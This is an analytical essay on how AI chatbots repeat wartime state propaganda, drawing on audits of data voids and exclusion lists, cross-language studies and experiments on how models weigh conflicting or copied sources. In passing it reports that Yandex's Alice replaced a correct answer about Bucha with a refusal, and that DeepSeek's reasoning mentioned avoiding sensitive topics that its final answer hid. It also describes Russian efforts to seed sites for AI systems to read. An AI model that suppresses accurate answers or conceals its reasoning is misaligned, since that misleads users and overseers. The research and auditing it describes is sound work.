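The files are strong evidence of what the agency intended but weak evidence that it succeeded. A contractor has an incentive to promise its client a lot, and Alyukov and colleagues note that Russian campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. At least three of the Wikipedia-style sites did go online, but their hosting company later blocked them.

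### Volnoye

The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a non-profit, tested data voids directly in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (October 2026). Researchers looked for topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media barely mention, then asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about them. Each model gave 128 answers on contested or false claims. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of those answers and Mistral in 71%.

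These totals hide a large difference in how the models repeated the claims. GDI gives the rates of flagging and of endorsement as shares of the answers that repeated a claim. As shares of all 128 answers, they come to roughly this:

| What the answer did | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| Did not repeat the claim | 30% | 29% |
| Repeated it but flagged or contradicted it | 42% | 14% |
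| Repeated it without judging it | 8% | 23% |
| Presented it as true | 20% | 34% |

An auditor would rate the two models equally bad if every repetition counted, but would report 20% and 34% if only endorsements did. Both figures are still well above the 5% from 2025, even though these models are newer, presumably because every question came from a data void.

GDI's main example is Volnoye, a village in Ukraine's Dnipropetrovsk region. On 19 July 2026 Russia's Ministry of Defence announced that its forces had "liberated" the village, and Russian state media carried the announcement. GDI says mainstream outlets did not report the capture because it had not happened. When the researchers asked whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, Mistral replied, "Yes, as of August 2026, Russia has taken control of the village". It named the ministry as its source and gave no warning.

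Claude also repeated the announcement but attributed it to the ministry and Russian state media. It added that every report it had found came from the news outlets Sputnik and TASS, and that both were citing the ministry's announcement. It had found no confirmation from Ukrainian officials, the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American think tank that tracks the front line, or the mapping project DeepState.

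The researchers asked Mistral the question eight times and got a different answer each time, so two people asking on the same afternoon could have reached opposite conclusions. Some answers stated that there was no evidence Russia had taken the village and noted that ISW did not list Volnoye among recent captures. Others attributed the claim to the ministry, with or without a warning that Russia sometimes exaggerates its gains. Others presented the capture as fact and added that there was no sign of Ukraine retaking the village.

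The spelling used in the question may have skewed the search. Volnoye is a Russian form of the name, and Ukrainians would normally write Vilne. A search for the Russian form will tend to match pages that use it.

A lack of coverage is evidence against a claim only to the extent that someone would probably have reported the event if it had happened. In the invented village case, the ministry's announcement left a 70% probability of capture. Suppose that monitors such as ISW record 90% of real captures within a month and never record a false one. A month without a record then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1, and the probability falls to 19%. On the first day, when the monitors might have recorded only 20% of real captures, the lack of a record would lower it only to about 65%. Claude's remark about ISW and DeepState was therefore good evidence in August but would have been very weak evidence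 on 20 July. A similar remark about a killing in a cellar would not be evidence at any date, because no mapping project would show the killing.

### What other audits count

NPR, the American public broadcaster, found that chatbots did much better. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR reporters and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions about 15 false claims spread by Russia, China and Iran, or by actors aligned with them. In July 2026 they put the questions to six popular chatbots with web access, which debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time. An answer passed only if it opened with a correction, analysed the claim accurately and reached the right conclusion, and NPR counted mixed answers as failures.

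One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. All six chatbots rejected the premise. The damage to a World Heritage Site was international news, so there was plenty of coverage to retrieve. NewsGuard had also written a fact-check of every claim in the test, whereas GDI looked for claims that reputable outlets had ignored. This difference probably explains much of the gap between the two results. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich whom NPR interviewed, has also found that AI tools make more errors when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

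Some of the failed responses were partly right. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine Le Point. The claim came from a video that imitated the magazine, and Le Point had never published it. Meta AI did mention that it could find no official confirmation, but only in its sixth paragraph, so a reader who stopped earlier would have seen a false claim attributed to a respectable source.

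NPR also compared chatbots with ordinary search, counting a search as failed if the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood. Search engines failed more often than the chatbots. The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the links below them. Google's summaries debunked most of the claims, while Microsoft Bing's mostly did not. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many "failed" answers gave useful context.

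The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a hawkish Washington think tank, counted citations instead of false claims, so its results depend on which outlets it calls propaganda. It labels media "state-aligned" if they follow a government's agenda and lack editorial independence, and its own regional experts decided which outlets qualified. The list includes the Pravda network, TASS and China Daily, but also Qatar's Al Jazeera and Turkey's Anadolu Agency. It leaves out the BBC, which is publicly funded but editorially independent.

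By that definition, 57% of the answers that FDD collected from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in late 2025 cited state-aligned propaganda. Al Jazeera alone appeared 52% of the time. If FDD counted both figures the same way, only about 5% of answers cited other outlets on the list but not Al Jazeera. Qatar funds the channel and has hosted Hamas's leaders, which is a reason for caution. But Al Jazeera had reporters inside Gaza while Israel kept foreign journalists out, so some of what FDD counted as propaganda may have been the closest thing to eyewitness testimony that a search could find.

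More worryingly, the memo found that the chatbots cited Pravda or TASS 20% of the time when asked neutral questions about the war in Ukraine. Claude cited Pravda when asked for the latest casualty figures, although an ordinary Google search for the same question returned no Pravda pages in its first 100 results.

A citation does not show how much the model relied on a page. GDI found that Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes searched the web without producing citations, so the researchers had to work out its sources from the text of its answers. FDD, by contrast, noticed that the chatbots' answers were often more balanced than the pages they cited.

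Miller, Perry and Devine studied a single source, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, in *GEO for Geopolitics*, written for the British think tank Demos. The foundation poses as a human-rights organisation, but Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group, founded it, and the EU and the United States have sanctioned it. The researchers took 50 claims from ten of its articles and asked five models about them in English, German and French. Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, reports that 16.6% of the answers endorsed the claims or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate, 30.9% discussed the topic without mentioning the sanctions, and 52% rejected or debunked the claims in some way.

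Across 3,000 answers, the models cited the foundation's material through 437 different links. Miller and colleagues call this "synthetic laundering", in which one source looks like many. The foundation's lurid claims included one that Ukraine was putting dead soldiers into meat products, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini cited a foundation article as evidence for it. No serious reporter would debunk such a story until it had spread, so while it stays obscure, no reliable coverage contradicts it.

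Demos also argues that the foundation set up its pages for AI systems to read. Miller says that 98% of the pages his team checked let AI crawlers take unlimited text. flyingpenguin replies that a common WordPress plugin applies this setting by default and that Demos's own website has it too. The objection is fair, since a setting that innocent sites share is almost no evidence of intent. In the same post, flyingpenguin complains that the researchers never checked whether models had learned the claims in training or retrieved them. OpenAI told Nilsson-Julien that the model in the test had since been retired and had been available only to developers. FDD's results suggest that the type of access matters. When its researchers repeated their questions through the developers' interface, Pravda appeared only about a fifth as often as in the ordinary chat windows.

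Reporters Without Borders (RSF), a press-freedom group, directly asked six chatbots for news from RT, Sputnik and other outlets under EU sanctions. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok complied, Google's Gemini and Mistral's Vibe did so after repeated requests, and only Meta AI refused, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026). Euronews' *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (2026) reports that some chatbots produced summaries even after reaching pages that said the outlets were under sanctions.

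RSF's test shows that the chatbots let users get around the EU's ban, but it shows little about deception, because someone who asks for RT's coverage knows whose account it is. The user who asked about Volnoye had not asked for the Russian government's view, but some of Mistral's answers presented it as fact.

### Exclusion lists

GDI tried the most obvious remedy, an *exclusion list* of 191 sites that the search may not return. Those sites turned up in the search results behind 30 of 34 answers from Claude without the list, and behind only one of 34 matching answers with it.

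The answers themselves hardly changed. Ten of the 34 agreed with the claim in one condition and 13 in the other. With so few answers, the trial could easily have missed an improvement of ten percentage points, so it does not show that the list was useless. But some answers still agreed with the claim after the sites were removed.

By May 2025, NewsGuard had similarly found that some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda but still repeated the same stories from other unreliable sites, Sadeghi writes. Pravda only republishes material from other sources, so its stories are also available elsewhere, and the network keeps adding new domains.

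NewsGuard reports much better results from its own trial in *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian Infection*. It says that two sets of its data, one of them reliability ratings for 35,000 publishers, "completely eliminated" a set of Russian false claims from a model's answers. Leading chatbots had repeated false claims one time in five when given the same prompts. NewsGuard sells this data, and it chose claims that it already knew to be false. Filtering out known false claims is much easier than judging a new announcement that nobody has had time to check.

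Exclusion also removes useful evidence, and none of these trials measured that loss. If the Russian ministry admitted losing a village, TASS would carry the admission, which would be some of the best evidence available because it went against the ministry's interest. A list that blocks TASS would block the admission too. If the list covered every outlet FDD calls state-aligned, it would also remove the work of Al Jazeera's reporters in Gaza.

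### When one belligerent is the only source

Chatbots now usually answer correctly about claims that reporters or fact-checkers have already examined, even when a government has published its version thousands of times. When one belligerent was the only source, the two models that GDI tested repeated its claim about seven times in ten. That exact rate may not generalize, because GDI tested so few models and chose the questions itself. The overall pattern is consistent with the audit by Alyukov and colleagues and with NewsGuard's own account of where chatbots fail.

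In these cases a system gains little by counting pages. It can still try to find where the claim started, and check whether anyone who could contradict it has been silent long enough for the silence to count as evidence. Claude did both for Volnoye, but not reliably, since a fifth of its answers in the test presented the belligerent's claim as true.

All of the audits that scored answers for accuracy asked about false or contested claims, so they can detect a chatbot that accepts claims too readily but not one that rejects them too readily. A chatbot that replied "there is no evidence for this" to every question about a war would score very well on them, even though it would be denying real captures and massacres.

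A test for both errors would also have to include true claims from a single source. Suppose a chatbot answers "yes" to 34% of false capture claims, the rate at which Mistral presented GDI's contested claims as true. If it also answers "yes" to 34% of real captures, its answer has a likelihood ratio of 1 and provides no evidence either way. If it answers "yes" to 81% of real captures, the ratio is about 2.4, the same as for the ministry's announcement in the village example. But if its "yes" is based on that announcement, it gives no further evidence to someone who has already heard the announcement.

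The resident's denial of the capture is also in a data void. If one local site has published her interview, a search will find only that page, so a filter that excluded the Volnoye claim would exclude her account as well. Over the following days, the ministry's version would probably appear on more pages, but hers might not.

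## How the language and wording of a question change the answer

The resident probably gave her interview in her own language. Someone who asks a chatbot about the village in that language may get both her denial and the ministry's announcement, while someone who asks in the ministry's language may get only the announcement. Neither would know that the other had received different facts.

When a chatbot searches the web, the user's words affect which pages it finds. The Russian spelling of Volnoye may have had this effect, and political vocabulary can too. "Special military operation" is the Russian government's name for its invasion of Ukraine, so a search for that phrase will tend to find pages that follow the government's line.

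Language also matters when a model answers from its training alone. In the training text, Hebrew words mostly followed other Hebrew words, so a model asked a question in Hebrew draws more heavily on what people have written in Hebrew. It still draws on text in other languages, because models apply much of what they learn in one language to others.

### State media in the training text

Governments can influence a model's answers in their own language without meaning to. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of a public training dataset for wording from articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found long matching passages in 3.1 million documents, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Only 12% of the matching documents were on known government or news sites,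 so blocking those sites would have left most of them in the dataset.

The researchers then gave an open model, Llama 2, additional training on scripted articles. After 6,400 of them, its answers in Chinese about China's government were more favourable than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The effect was weaker in languages that share less of their script with Chinese. Commercial models showed a similar pattern. Research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in different languages, without knowing which language each answer came from. They picked the Chinese answer as more favourable to the government 75% of the time when the questions were about China, and about half the time when they were about other subjects.

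Those models are old, but the team has repeated the work. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* describes a test of GPT-5.5 on the politics of 38 countries, each home to most speakers of its language. The less free a country's press, the more the answers in its language favoured those in power, compared with answers in English. Messing (2026), one of the researchers, reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers for current models (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship).

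The problem is probably worst in languages with little text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found that state media supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in a large web collection and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones, but only about 0.2% of English pages in 2025. These figures count independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as state media. Outlets whose content a government controls still supplied about 10% of the Uyghur pages and 5% of the Belarusian ones.

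A model's intended audience doesn't reliably predict how it will answer. In *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) compared four open models built on the same base, some adapted for Ukrainian or Russian speakers, and asked them about ten wartime narratives, including denials of the massacre in Bucha. When the questions were in Russian, a model adapted for Ukrainians resisted the Russian claims least, while the model adapted for Russians rejected them most strongly.

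### Death tolls in the languages of opposing sides

In an early experiment, *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025) measured how much a question's language could change the death toll GPT-3.5 gave. They randomly chose 50 Israeli airstrikes on Palestinians and 50 Turkish airstrikes on Kurds from a database of conflict events. They gave the model the dates and places and asked how many people were killed in each strike. They asked each question 50 times in the attacker's language and 50 times in the language of the people attacked.

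The average death toll was 34% lower in Hebrew than in Arabic, and 33% lower in Turkish than in Kurdish, with standard errors of 11 and 12 points. Steinert and Kazenwadel divided each difference by the midpoint of the two figures, so a 34% gap could mean 17 deaths in Hebrew and 24 in Arabic. The attacker's language gave the lower figure in both pairs, even though Hebrew has far fewer speakers than Arabic and Turkish has far more than Kurdish, so the amount of text in each language can't explain the pattern.

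The 34% average gap also leaves out answers that denied the strike or described a different event, which were much more common in the attackers' languages. Counting them as zero deaths would raise the gap to more than 50%. Many of the Turkish-language answers about Kurds killed in Turkish airstrikes instead described 13 Turks found dead in a cave, whom the Kurdish militant group PKK had executed in 2021.

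The researchers found that death tolls in Arabic news reports from the days after the strikes closely matched those in the database, which relies mostly on international media. GPT-3.5's figures were much higher than the newspapers', in Hebrew as well as Arabic. This suggests that the model was not simply repeating exaggerated reports from the Arabic press.

Steinert and Kazenwadel attribute the error to the model's failure to connect each strike with its own death toll. The model gave the toll of a deadlier, better-known attack, or the running total for a whole campaign, because those numbers appeared more often near similar words. The deadliest attacks get the most coverage in the victims' language, so the error raised the figures most in that language. In the attacker's language, the model often had no reported death toll to draw on. The researchers found a Turkish news report with a death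 toll for only one of the 50 Turkish strikes.

This explanation is an inference, because they could not inspect the training text and had no archive of Hebrew or Kurdish news. But it fits the evidence better than deliberate exaggeration does, and it means that a difference that looks political can come largely from confusing one event with another.

A small check on GPT-4, using ten strikes from each conflict, found gaps in the same direction but fewer exact figures. Both models are now several generations old and could not search during the experiment. The 34% is therefore a historical result, and current chatbots may do better or worse.

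### The war in Ukraine in 112 languages

Language still affects how current models judge a war. In September 2026, *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) asked GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash how far they agreed with ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Ukrainian statements. Each score is their average agreement with the Russian side minus their average agreement with the Ukrainian side, on a scale from −100 to 100, so a negative score favors Ukraine. The score was −70 in Ukrainian, −54 in Swedish, −45 in Russian and −27 in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic.

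The models' answers leaned towards Ukraine in all 112 languages, but how far they leaned followed real political divisions. Among 41 donor countries, those whose languages produced more pro-Ukrainian answers had also given Ukraine more aid relative to the size of their economies, with a correlation of −0.71.

Some of the variation may not be political. A model that understood nothing and gave every statement the same rating would score zero, so a poor grasp of Sango could be mistaken for a pro-Russian leaning. Chupilkin also relied on automatic translation and checking. Neither problem easily explains the 25-point gap between Ukrainian and Russian, since models are trained on a great deal of Russian text.

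*The AI lens of cognitive warfare* (Samokhodskyi, 2026) reports a more direct test of facts by the Policy Genome project, which published the results in January 2026. Samokhodskyi asked six chatbots seven questions about Russian narratives in English, Ukrainian and Russian. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok answered 86–95% of the questions correctly and never endorsed propaganda. DeepSeek was accurate in English and Ukrainian, but two of its seven Russian answers (29%) used Kremlin terms, such as calling Ukraine's 2014 revolution a "coup".

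Alice, the chatbot of the Russian company Yandex, endorsed the Kremlin's position in six of its seven Russian answers and refused to answer six of the seven questions in English. Samokhodskyi writes in *I tested Russia's AI* that when asked in Russian whether the Bucha massacre had been staged, Alice said it had. He told Nilsson-Julien in *Russia's war in Ukraine* that when asked in English, it wrote a correct answer and then replaced it with a refusal. He recorded the change on video.

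Differences in training text can't explain that replacement, because the model had already produced the right answer. Some filter or rule must have removed it. *Do language models favor their home countries?* calls such rules guardrails and separates them from bias in the data. In that study, DeepSeek's intermediate reasoning about how to rate China's leader, Xi Jinping, often mentioned avoiding sensitive topics such as Taiwan, although its final answer did not mention them. A user who sees only a refusal or a bland answer usually can't tell whether a guardrail or biased data caused it.

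Samokhodskyi calls Alice's behaviour an information weapon, but he writes in *Auditing AI in the Age of Conflict and Propaganda*, his description of the method, that the audit does not aim to prove intent or cause. The recording is good evidence of censorship, but the percentages are much weaker evidence because a single changed answer moves a chatbot's score in one language by 14 points.

Changing the language doesn't always matter. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) found that chatbots cited sources attributed to the Russian state in 12 of 60 answers in Spanish and Italian, and in 9 of 60 in French and German. A difference that small could easily be chance. But the five languages ISD tested did not include Russian or Ukrainian, the two in which the available texts differ most about this war.

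### Loaded words in Persian

A user can also change the answer by rewording the question in the same language. Factnameh and Gazzetta's *How five AI models source Iran-related information in Persian* describes a pilot in which native speakers asked six questions on each of six topics, including protests, the nuclear programme and compulsory hijab. For each topic, one question was neutral, one asked about the future, two used the vocabulary of the state or the opposition, and two asked the model to check a claim from one side. Some questions were repeated in English, bringing the total to 48 prompts for each of five models, all with web search on.

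The state used terms such as "sedition" and "hybrid war" for protests. When a question used such terms, ChatGPT and Claude tended to treat the description as one side's claim and add other accounts. Gemini, DeepSeek and Mistral often adopted the description, repeated its reasoning and found sources to support it. A small change in a question's wording could shift the answer from human-rights documentation to state-aligned claims.

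The models also relied on different sources. State-aligned media made up 2% of ChatGPT's citations, compared with 16% of DeepSeek's and Mistral's. Claude drew heavily on human-rights groups and research. Gemini took 20% of its citations from Persian media in exile and none from international media. That may explain why its answers strongly criticized the government when the question was neutral, yet changed so much when it wasn't.

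Factnameh and Gazzetta call this a pilot and don't claim statistical certainty. They used models from 2025 and had to change the version of Mistral partway through. More importantly, they scored how far an answer followed or challenged the state's account, not whether it was correct. If the Iranian government is right about something, an answer that agrees with it still counts as state-aligned. The pilot is good evidence that some models follow the user's lead, but following the opposition's lead is no more reliable a way to reach the truth than following the state's.

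### Facts and framing

Two answers disagree about a fact if they can't both be true, such as death tolls of 17 and 24. They disagree about *framing* if they accept the same events but choose different words, details or emphasis. Li and colleagues give an example from English-language state media, in which Russian outlets wrote that Crimea "rejoined" Russia and Ukrainian outlets wrote that Russia "annexed" it. Both accept that Russia took control of Crimea in 2014, but the verbs imply different views on whether it had any right to.

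Framing can affect how readers judge testimony even when every fact is correct. *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (2026) counted the phrases that four models used about the war in Ukraine. The models described Russia as continuing to advance "despite Ukrainian resistance" 30 times, and Ukraine as holding despite Russian challenges six times. They used "claims" for Russia 224 times, and "denies" for Ukraine 20 times but for Russia only once. Because a denial responds to someone else's account, a resident quoted only as denying something may seem to have no account of her own.

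In *Propaganda Signals in LLMs*, presented at the language-technology conference ACL, Shabat, Guy and Radinsky (2026) measured framing by what they call *perspectival divergence*. They paired each neutral English statement of an event in the war with a Russian-oriented and a Ukrainian-oriented text from news outlets and Telegram channels. After a model wrote about the event, a program estimated how close the model's text was in meaning to each of the two. They also looked for five kinds of technique, including emotional manipulation and the choice of place names.

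Each model had its own leaning and its own mix of techniques, and both stayed fairly stable when the prompts changed. Standard tests of factual accuracy did not detect either. So a model can pass these tests and still favour one side's account, even when every question is in neutral English.

An answer can be closer to one side's account and still be accurate. If Ukrainian reports of a massacre are true and Russian reports deny it, an accurate answer will be closer to the Ukrainian text, and an answer exactly halfway between the two would be wrong.

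An omission can also turn framing into a factual problem. In *Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's Chinese artificial intelligence distorts perceptions*, DeepSeek's reply to a question about Bucha states that reports of civilian casualties emerged after Russian troops withdrew, and that international bodies began investigations. Both statements are true, but the passage omits who killed the civilians, which is what someone asking about Bucha most needs to know.

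Some questions mix the two kinds of disagreement. When Samokhodskyi asked who "provoked" the conflict in Ukraine, Grok replied that it "depends on one's perspective". He counts this as false balance, because courts and UN investigators have established that Russia was the aggressor. Who invaded is a settled fact, but "provoked" also invites a judgement about motives and earlier events, and people who accept that fact still differ on those. A good answer would state the fact first, then attribute each judgement to the people who make it.

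### Comparing answers across languages

Asking the same question in several languages can reveal a problem that no single answer would show. If a chatbot gives 17 deaths in one language and 24 in another, at least one figure is wrong, or the two refer to different things. A refusal in only one language suggests a filter or missing coverage. Asking in a second language may also turn up a local newspaper, a witness's name or a street that was missing from the first answer, which is usually the most valuable result.

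Comparing languages requires more than one answer in each, because answers can differ by chance alone. Mistral gave eight different answers to the same question about Volnoye. The translation has to keep the question neutral, and a search should use the local spelling of place names. English isn't a neutral standard for judging the other answers. Li and colleagues gave four older models articles from state media and asked them which country disputed territories belonged to. Governments' English-language articles, aimed at foreigners, pulled the answers further apart than their domestic articles did.

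When a model gives the same answer in several languages, the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same model produced every answer and the pages it drew on may be translations of one statement. A claim from the Pravda network, for example, could appear in dozens of languages and still have a single source.

Averaging a model's answers across languages does not solve this. Suppose a strike killed ten people and the model gives a death toll of 17 in Hebrew and 24 in Arabic. The average is 20.5, about twice the true number and further from it than the Hebrew answer. Averaging cancels errors when some are too high and others too low, but Steinert and Kazenwadel found figures that were too high in both languages. The average also depends on which languages someone includes, and on whether they count a denial of the strike as zero or leave it out.

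Mixing the sources before the model answers has a similar weakness, since the answers can be the same in every language and still be wrong. When Li and colleagues gave models state media from all the countries claiming a territory, the answers were more consistent across languages than when each language had only its own country's media. But they also agreed least with Wikipedia, which the researchers used as their standard of accuracy. Wikipedia is an imperfect authority on disputed borders, and newer models may handle the mixture better.

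Averaging two answers can fail even when both are reasonable. In the village example, a system that finds only the ministry's announcement should put the probability of capture at 70%. If a search in the resident's language also finds her denial, the system should lower the probability to 31%. The average is about 50%, but someone who has both answers should use 31%, because it is already based on both the announcement and the denial.

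## How language models choose between conflicting sources

If a search finds both the ministry's announcement and the resident's denial, the model must write one answer with both accounts in its input. Researchers study this step by giving models contradictory documents and changing only who made a statement or how often it appears.

### Government offices, newspapers and individuals

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open models on 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts. The people, buildings and organisations in the pairs are fictional, so no model could have learned the answers in training. In one pair, two tables about a woman called Sarah Kim differ only in her date of birth (15 October 1986 in one, 14 August 1987 in the other). The researchers attributed the tables to invented government offices, newspapers, named people and social media users.

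The model answers A or B, and the researchers record the probability it gives to each letter. They do this once without naming any sources and once with the sources named. The *source preference* is the difference:

source preference = probability of A with sources − probability of A without sources

For example, suppose (with invented percentages) that a model gives the 1986 date a probability of 52% when neither table has a source. The researchers then attribute the 1986 table to the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights and the 1987 table to a social media user, and the probability rises to 70%. The model's preference for the registry is 18 points. Many models favour a table because of its position, so the researchers ran every pair in both orders.

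The models' combined rankings placed government offices first and newspapers second, ahead of named people and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models favoured both kinds of institution over both kinds of individual. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and users with more followers. When the researchers presented the circulation figures as article ID numbers, the preference disappeared, so the models were not just responding to large numbers.

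A resident who posts about her street from an account with 40 followers would be near the bottom of this ranking, and the ministry would be at the top. But the experiment may exaggerate her disadvantage, because its government offices were well placed to answer the questions. A civil registry is usually the best source for a date of birth, but a defence ministry is not obviously the best source on who holds a village. The experiment did not test whether models treat these two kinds of office differently.

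Whether information has a named source can matter more than what kind of source it is. Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, favoured government offices over social media users by 3.4 points, but over tables marked "No source available" by 29.6 points. All 13 models favoured information with a source over information without one. The resident's account may therefore lose more weight if a retrieved passage leaves out who was speaking than it does because she is a private individual.

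Schuster and colleagues also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the model stated the same preference it had shown in its choices, but more strongly. In 38, it stated the opposite preference. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a source is reliable may therefore get an answer that doesn't match how the model uses that source.

### A second witness or a second copy

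When two social media users contradict a government office, a model might favor the users' claim because two people made it or because it appears twice. To separate these explanations, the researchers compared three arrangements with the original conflict between one user and one office.

| What the model saw from social media | Second user? | Repeated text? | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| One table credited to two users | Yes | No | 6.2 points |
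| The same user's table, shown twice | No | Yes | 30.0 points |
| Identical tables from two users | Yes | Yes | 33.9 points |

The models still favoured the government office when a single table was credited to two users. All 13 models switched to the social media source in both arrangements that repeated the text. Adding a second copy shifted their preference by about 30 points, while crediting a second person shifted it by only four to six.

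This is *repetition bias*, a tendency to favour a statement because it appears more often, whoever made it. Models should do nearly the reverse, since a copy adds nothing and a second independent witness can count as much as the first. Giving the second user little weight is defensible here, because two accounts that post identical tables have probably copied from somewhere, but there is no such defence for giving 30 points to one user's repeated table. Most models even favoured an unsourced claim shown twice over a claim with a named source shown once.

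Repetition worked against the government in the experiment, but in the village example the ministry would benefit from both its official status and the forty articles repeating its words.

Repeating a claim can sway a language model even when the wording changes. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) describes a test called GroupQA, in which paraphrases of one document changed models' answers more readily than the same number of different documents did.

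### Instructions and retraining

The simplest remedy is to tell the model not to favor information because it is repeated. Schuster and colleagues instructed models to assess each source's credibility and added that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice". This weakened the bias, but only the largest Llama model returned to the ranking it had shown without repetition.

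Additional training worked better. The researchers made two copies of Gemma-3-4B and left one, the teacher, unchanged. They recorded the teacher's probabilities for each conflict with no table repeated, then trained the other copy, the student, to give the same probabilities when one of the tables appeared twice. A smaller part of the training penalised the student for departing from the teacher when nothing was repeated, so that it would keep its original preferences among sources.

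The student model was trained on newspapers and named people, then tested on government offices and social media users. With an added instruction to consider credibility, the shift caused by repetition fell from 45.9 points to 9.6 when a government office contradicted a table without a source. The student kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government office. Each training run took less than an hour on one graphics card.

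This method removes the advantage of repetition but keeps the model's ranking of sources, so a model that favours ministries over residents will still do so. The researchers applied the method to only one small model and used exact copies, which are less common in news than reworded ones.

The wider experiment has limits too. All the questions were in English, and none concerned a war. The models date from 2024 and 2025, had 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, and had to choose an answer without reasoning first. Current chatbots differ from these models in all three respects.

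### Newer models that are told who copied whom

In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested 13 models, including several recent commercial ones, on 500 fictional situations. In one part of the test, two sources disagreed. One had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight, no better than chance. The researchers then swapped the two records, which would reverse every choice made by a listener who relied on past accuracy.

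| Model | Identified the better source | Change in choices after the swap | Effect of independent observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points | 0.7 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 points | 27 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 points | 55 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points | 70 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points | 0.4 points |

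All six models could identify the source with the better record, but some hardly used that information when choosing. The last column shows how much each model's choices depended on whether the reports came from separate observations or a single one. GPT-5.4 responded strongly to this difference but weakly to past accuracy. A model like that might discount the forty articles properly and still give almost no weight to the ministry's bad record on massacres.

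These figures depend on how the test is set up. In another part of the test, GPT-6 Sol's choices changed by 42 points when two speakers had separate observations instead of a shared one. Changing the order of the reports shifted Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 44 points but GPT-6 Sol's by only 0.2, so a search engine's ranking of pages could influence one model's answer and not another's.

The newer models did more than count statements. Repeating a report changed Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 2 points, and adding a second speaker who passed on the same report changed them by about 6. Giving the second speaker a separate observation changed them by a further 59. This order of importance is roughly right, but the scenarios stated where each speaker's information came from, which news articles often don't.

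Specific instructions also helped these models more than the older ones. When Zhang and colleagues restated the relevant facts about each source, the effect of swapping the records on Qwen3.5-27B rose from 1 point to 26. When they put the facts in a structured format and added a rule for weighing them, the effect rose to 64 points. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B still gave almost no weight to past accuracy, though the rule made it respond more to the sources' independence.

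*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tested whether models could discount dependent reports by the right amount. Each problem had a yes-or-no answer and two sources, and each source issued three reports that were individually right 65% of the time. The prompt stated how strongly the errors in one source's reports were correlated. Three agreeing reports should count as three if their errors are independent, as 1.70 at a correlation of 0.3, as 1.27 at 0.6, and as one if they are perfect copies.

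Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, both set to low reasoning, weighted the reports almost exactly right. At a correlation of 0.3, for example, Opus counted three agreeing reports as 1.700. Claude Haiku 5.5, with reasoning off, counted three perfect copies as 2.9 reports. This suggests that reasoning before answering helps, but the models differ in other ways, so the test can't isolate its effect.

The researchers then told the models to count each source only once. This made Haiku more accurate when the reports were perfect copies, but it made Opus less accurate when they were independent, because Opus followed the instruction exactly and discarded good evidence. The same rule would undercount the evidence from a news agency with correspondents in three different streets, since it would treat their three observations as one.

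These results show that the best models can do the calculation when they are given the numbers. In practice, nobody provides the correlation between forty articles about a village, so the difficulty is finding out which articles were copied from others.

### Copied news stories

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) examined 200,000 English-language news articles from 2017 to 2019 and linked 18.9% to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is higher because the sample contained only about 28% of the collection and so missed many matching articles.

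They then wrote short news reports containing false claims about invented people and asked four models whether each claim was true. The table shows how often each model accepted the false claims.

| Model | One report | Three identical reports | Three reworded reports | Three identical reports, labelled as one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
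| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

The two smaller models treated copies as confirmation, even when a note said all the reports were reprints of one wire story. Gemini 2.5 Pro did not respond significantly to identical copies, but it accepted every claim that appeared in three different wordings. Rewording a ministry's statement would be enough to produce this effect.

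The note made Gemini 2.5 Pro overcorrect. The model accepted these claims about 64% of the time when it saw one report, and it should have accepted them at the same rate with the note. Instead it accepted none, and it rejected every true claim that carried the same note. If the model saw three reprints of a single survivor's account, accurately labeling them as reprints could lead it to dismiss her account.

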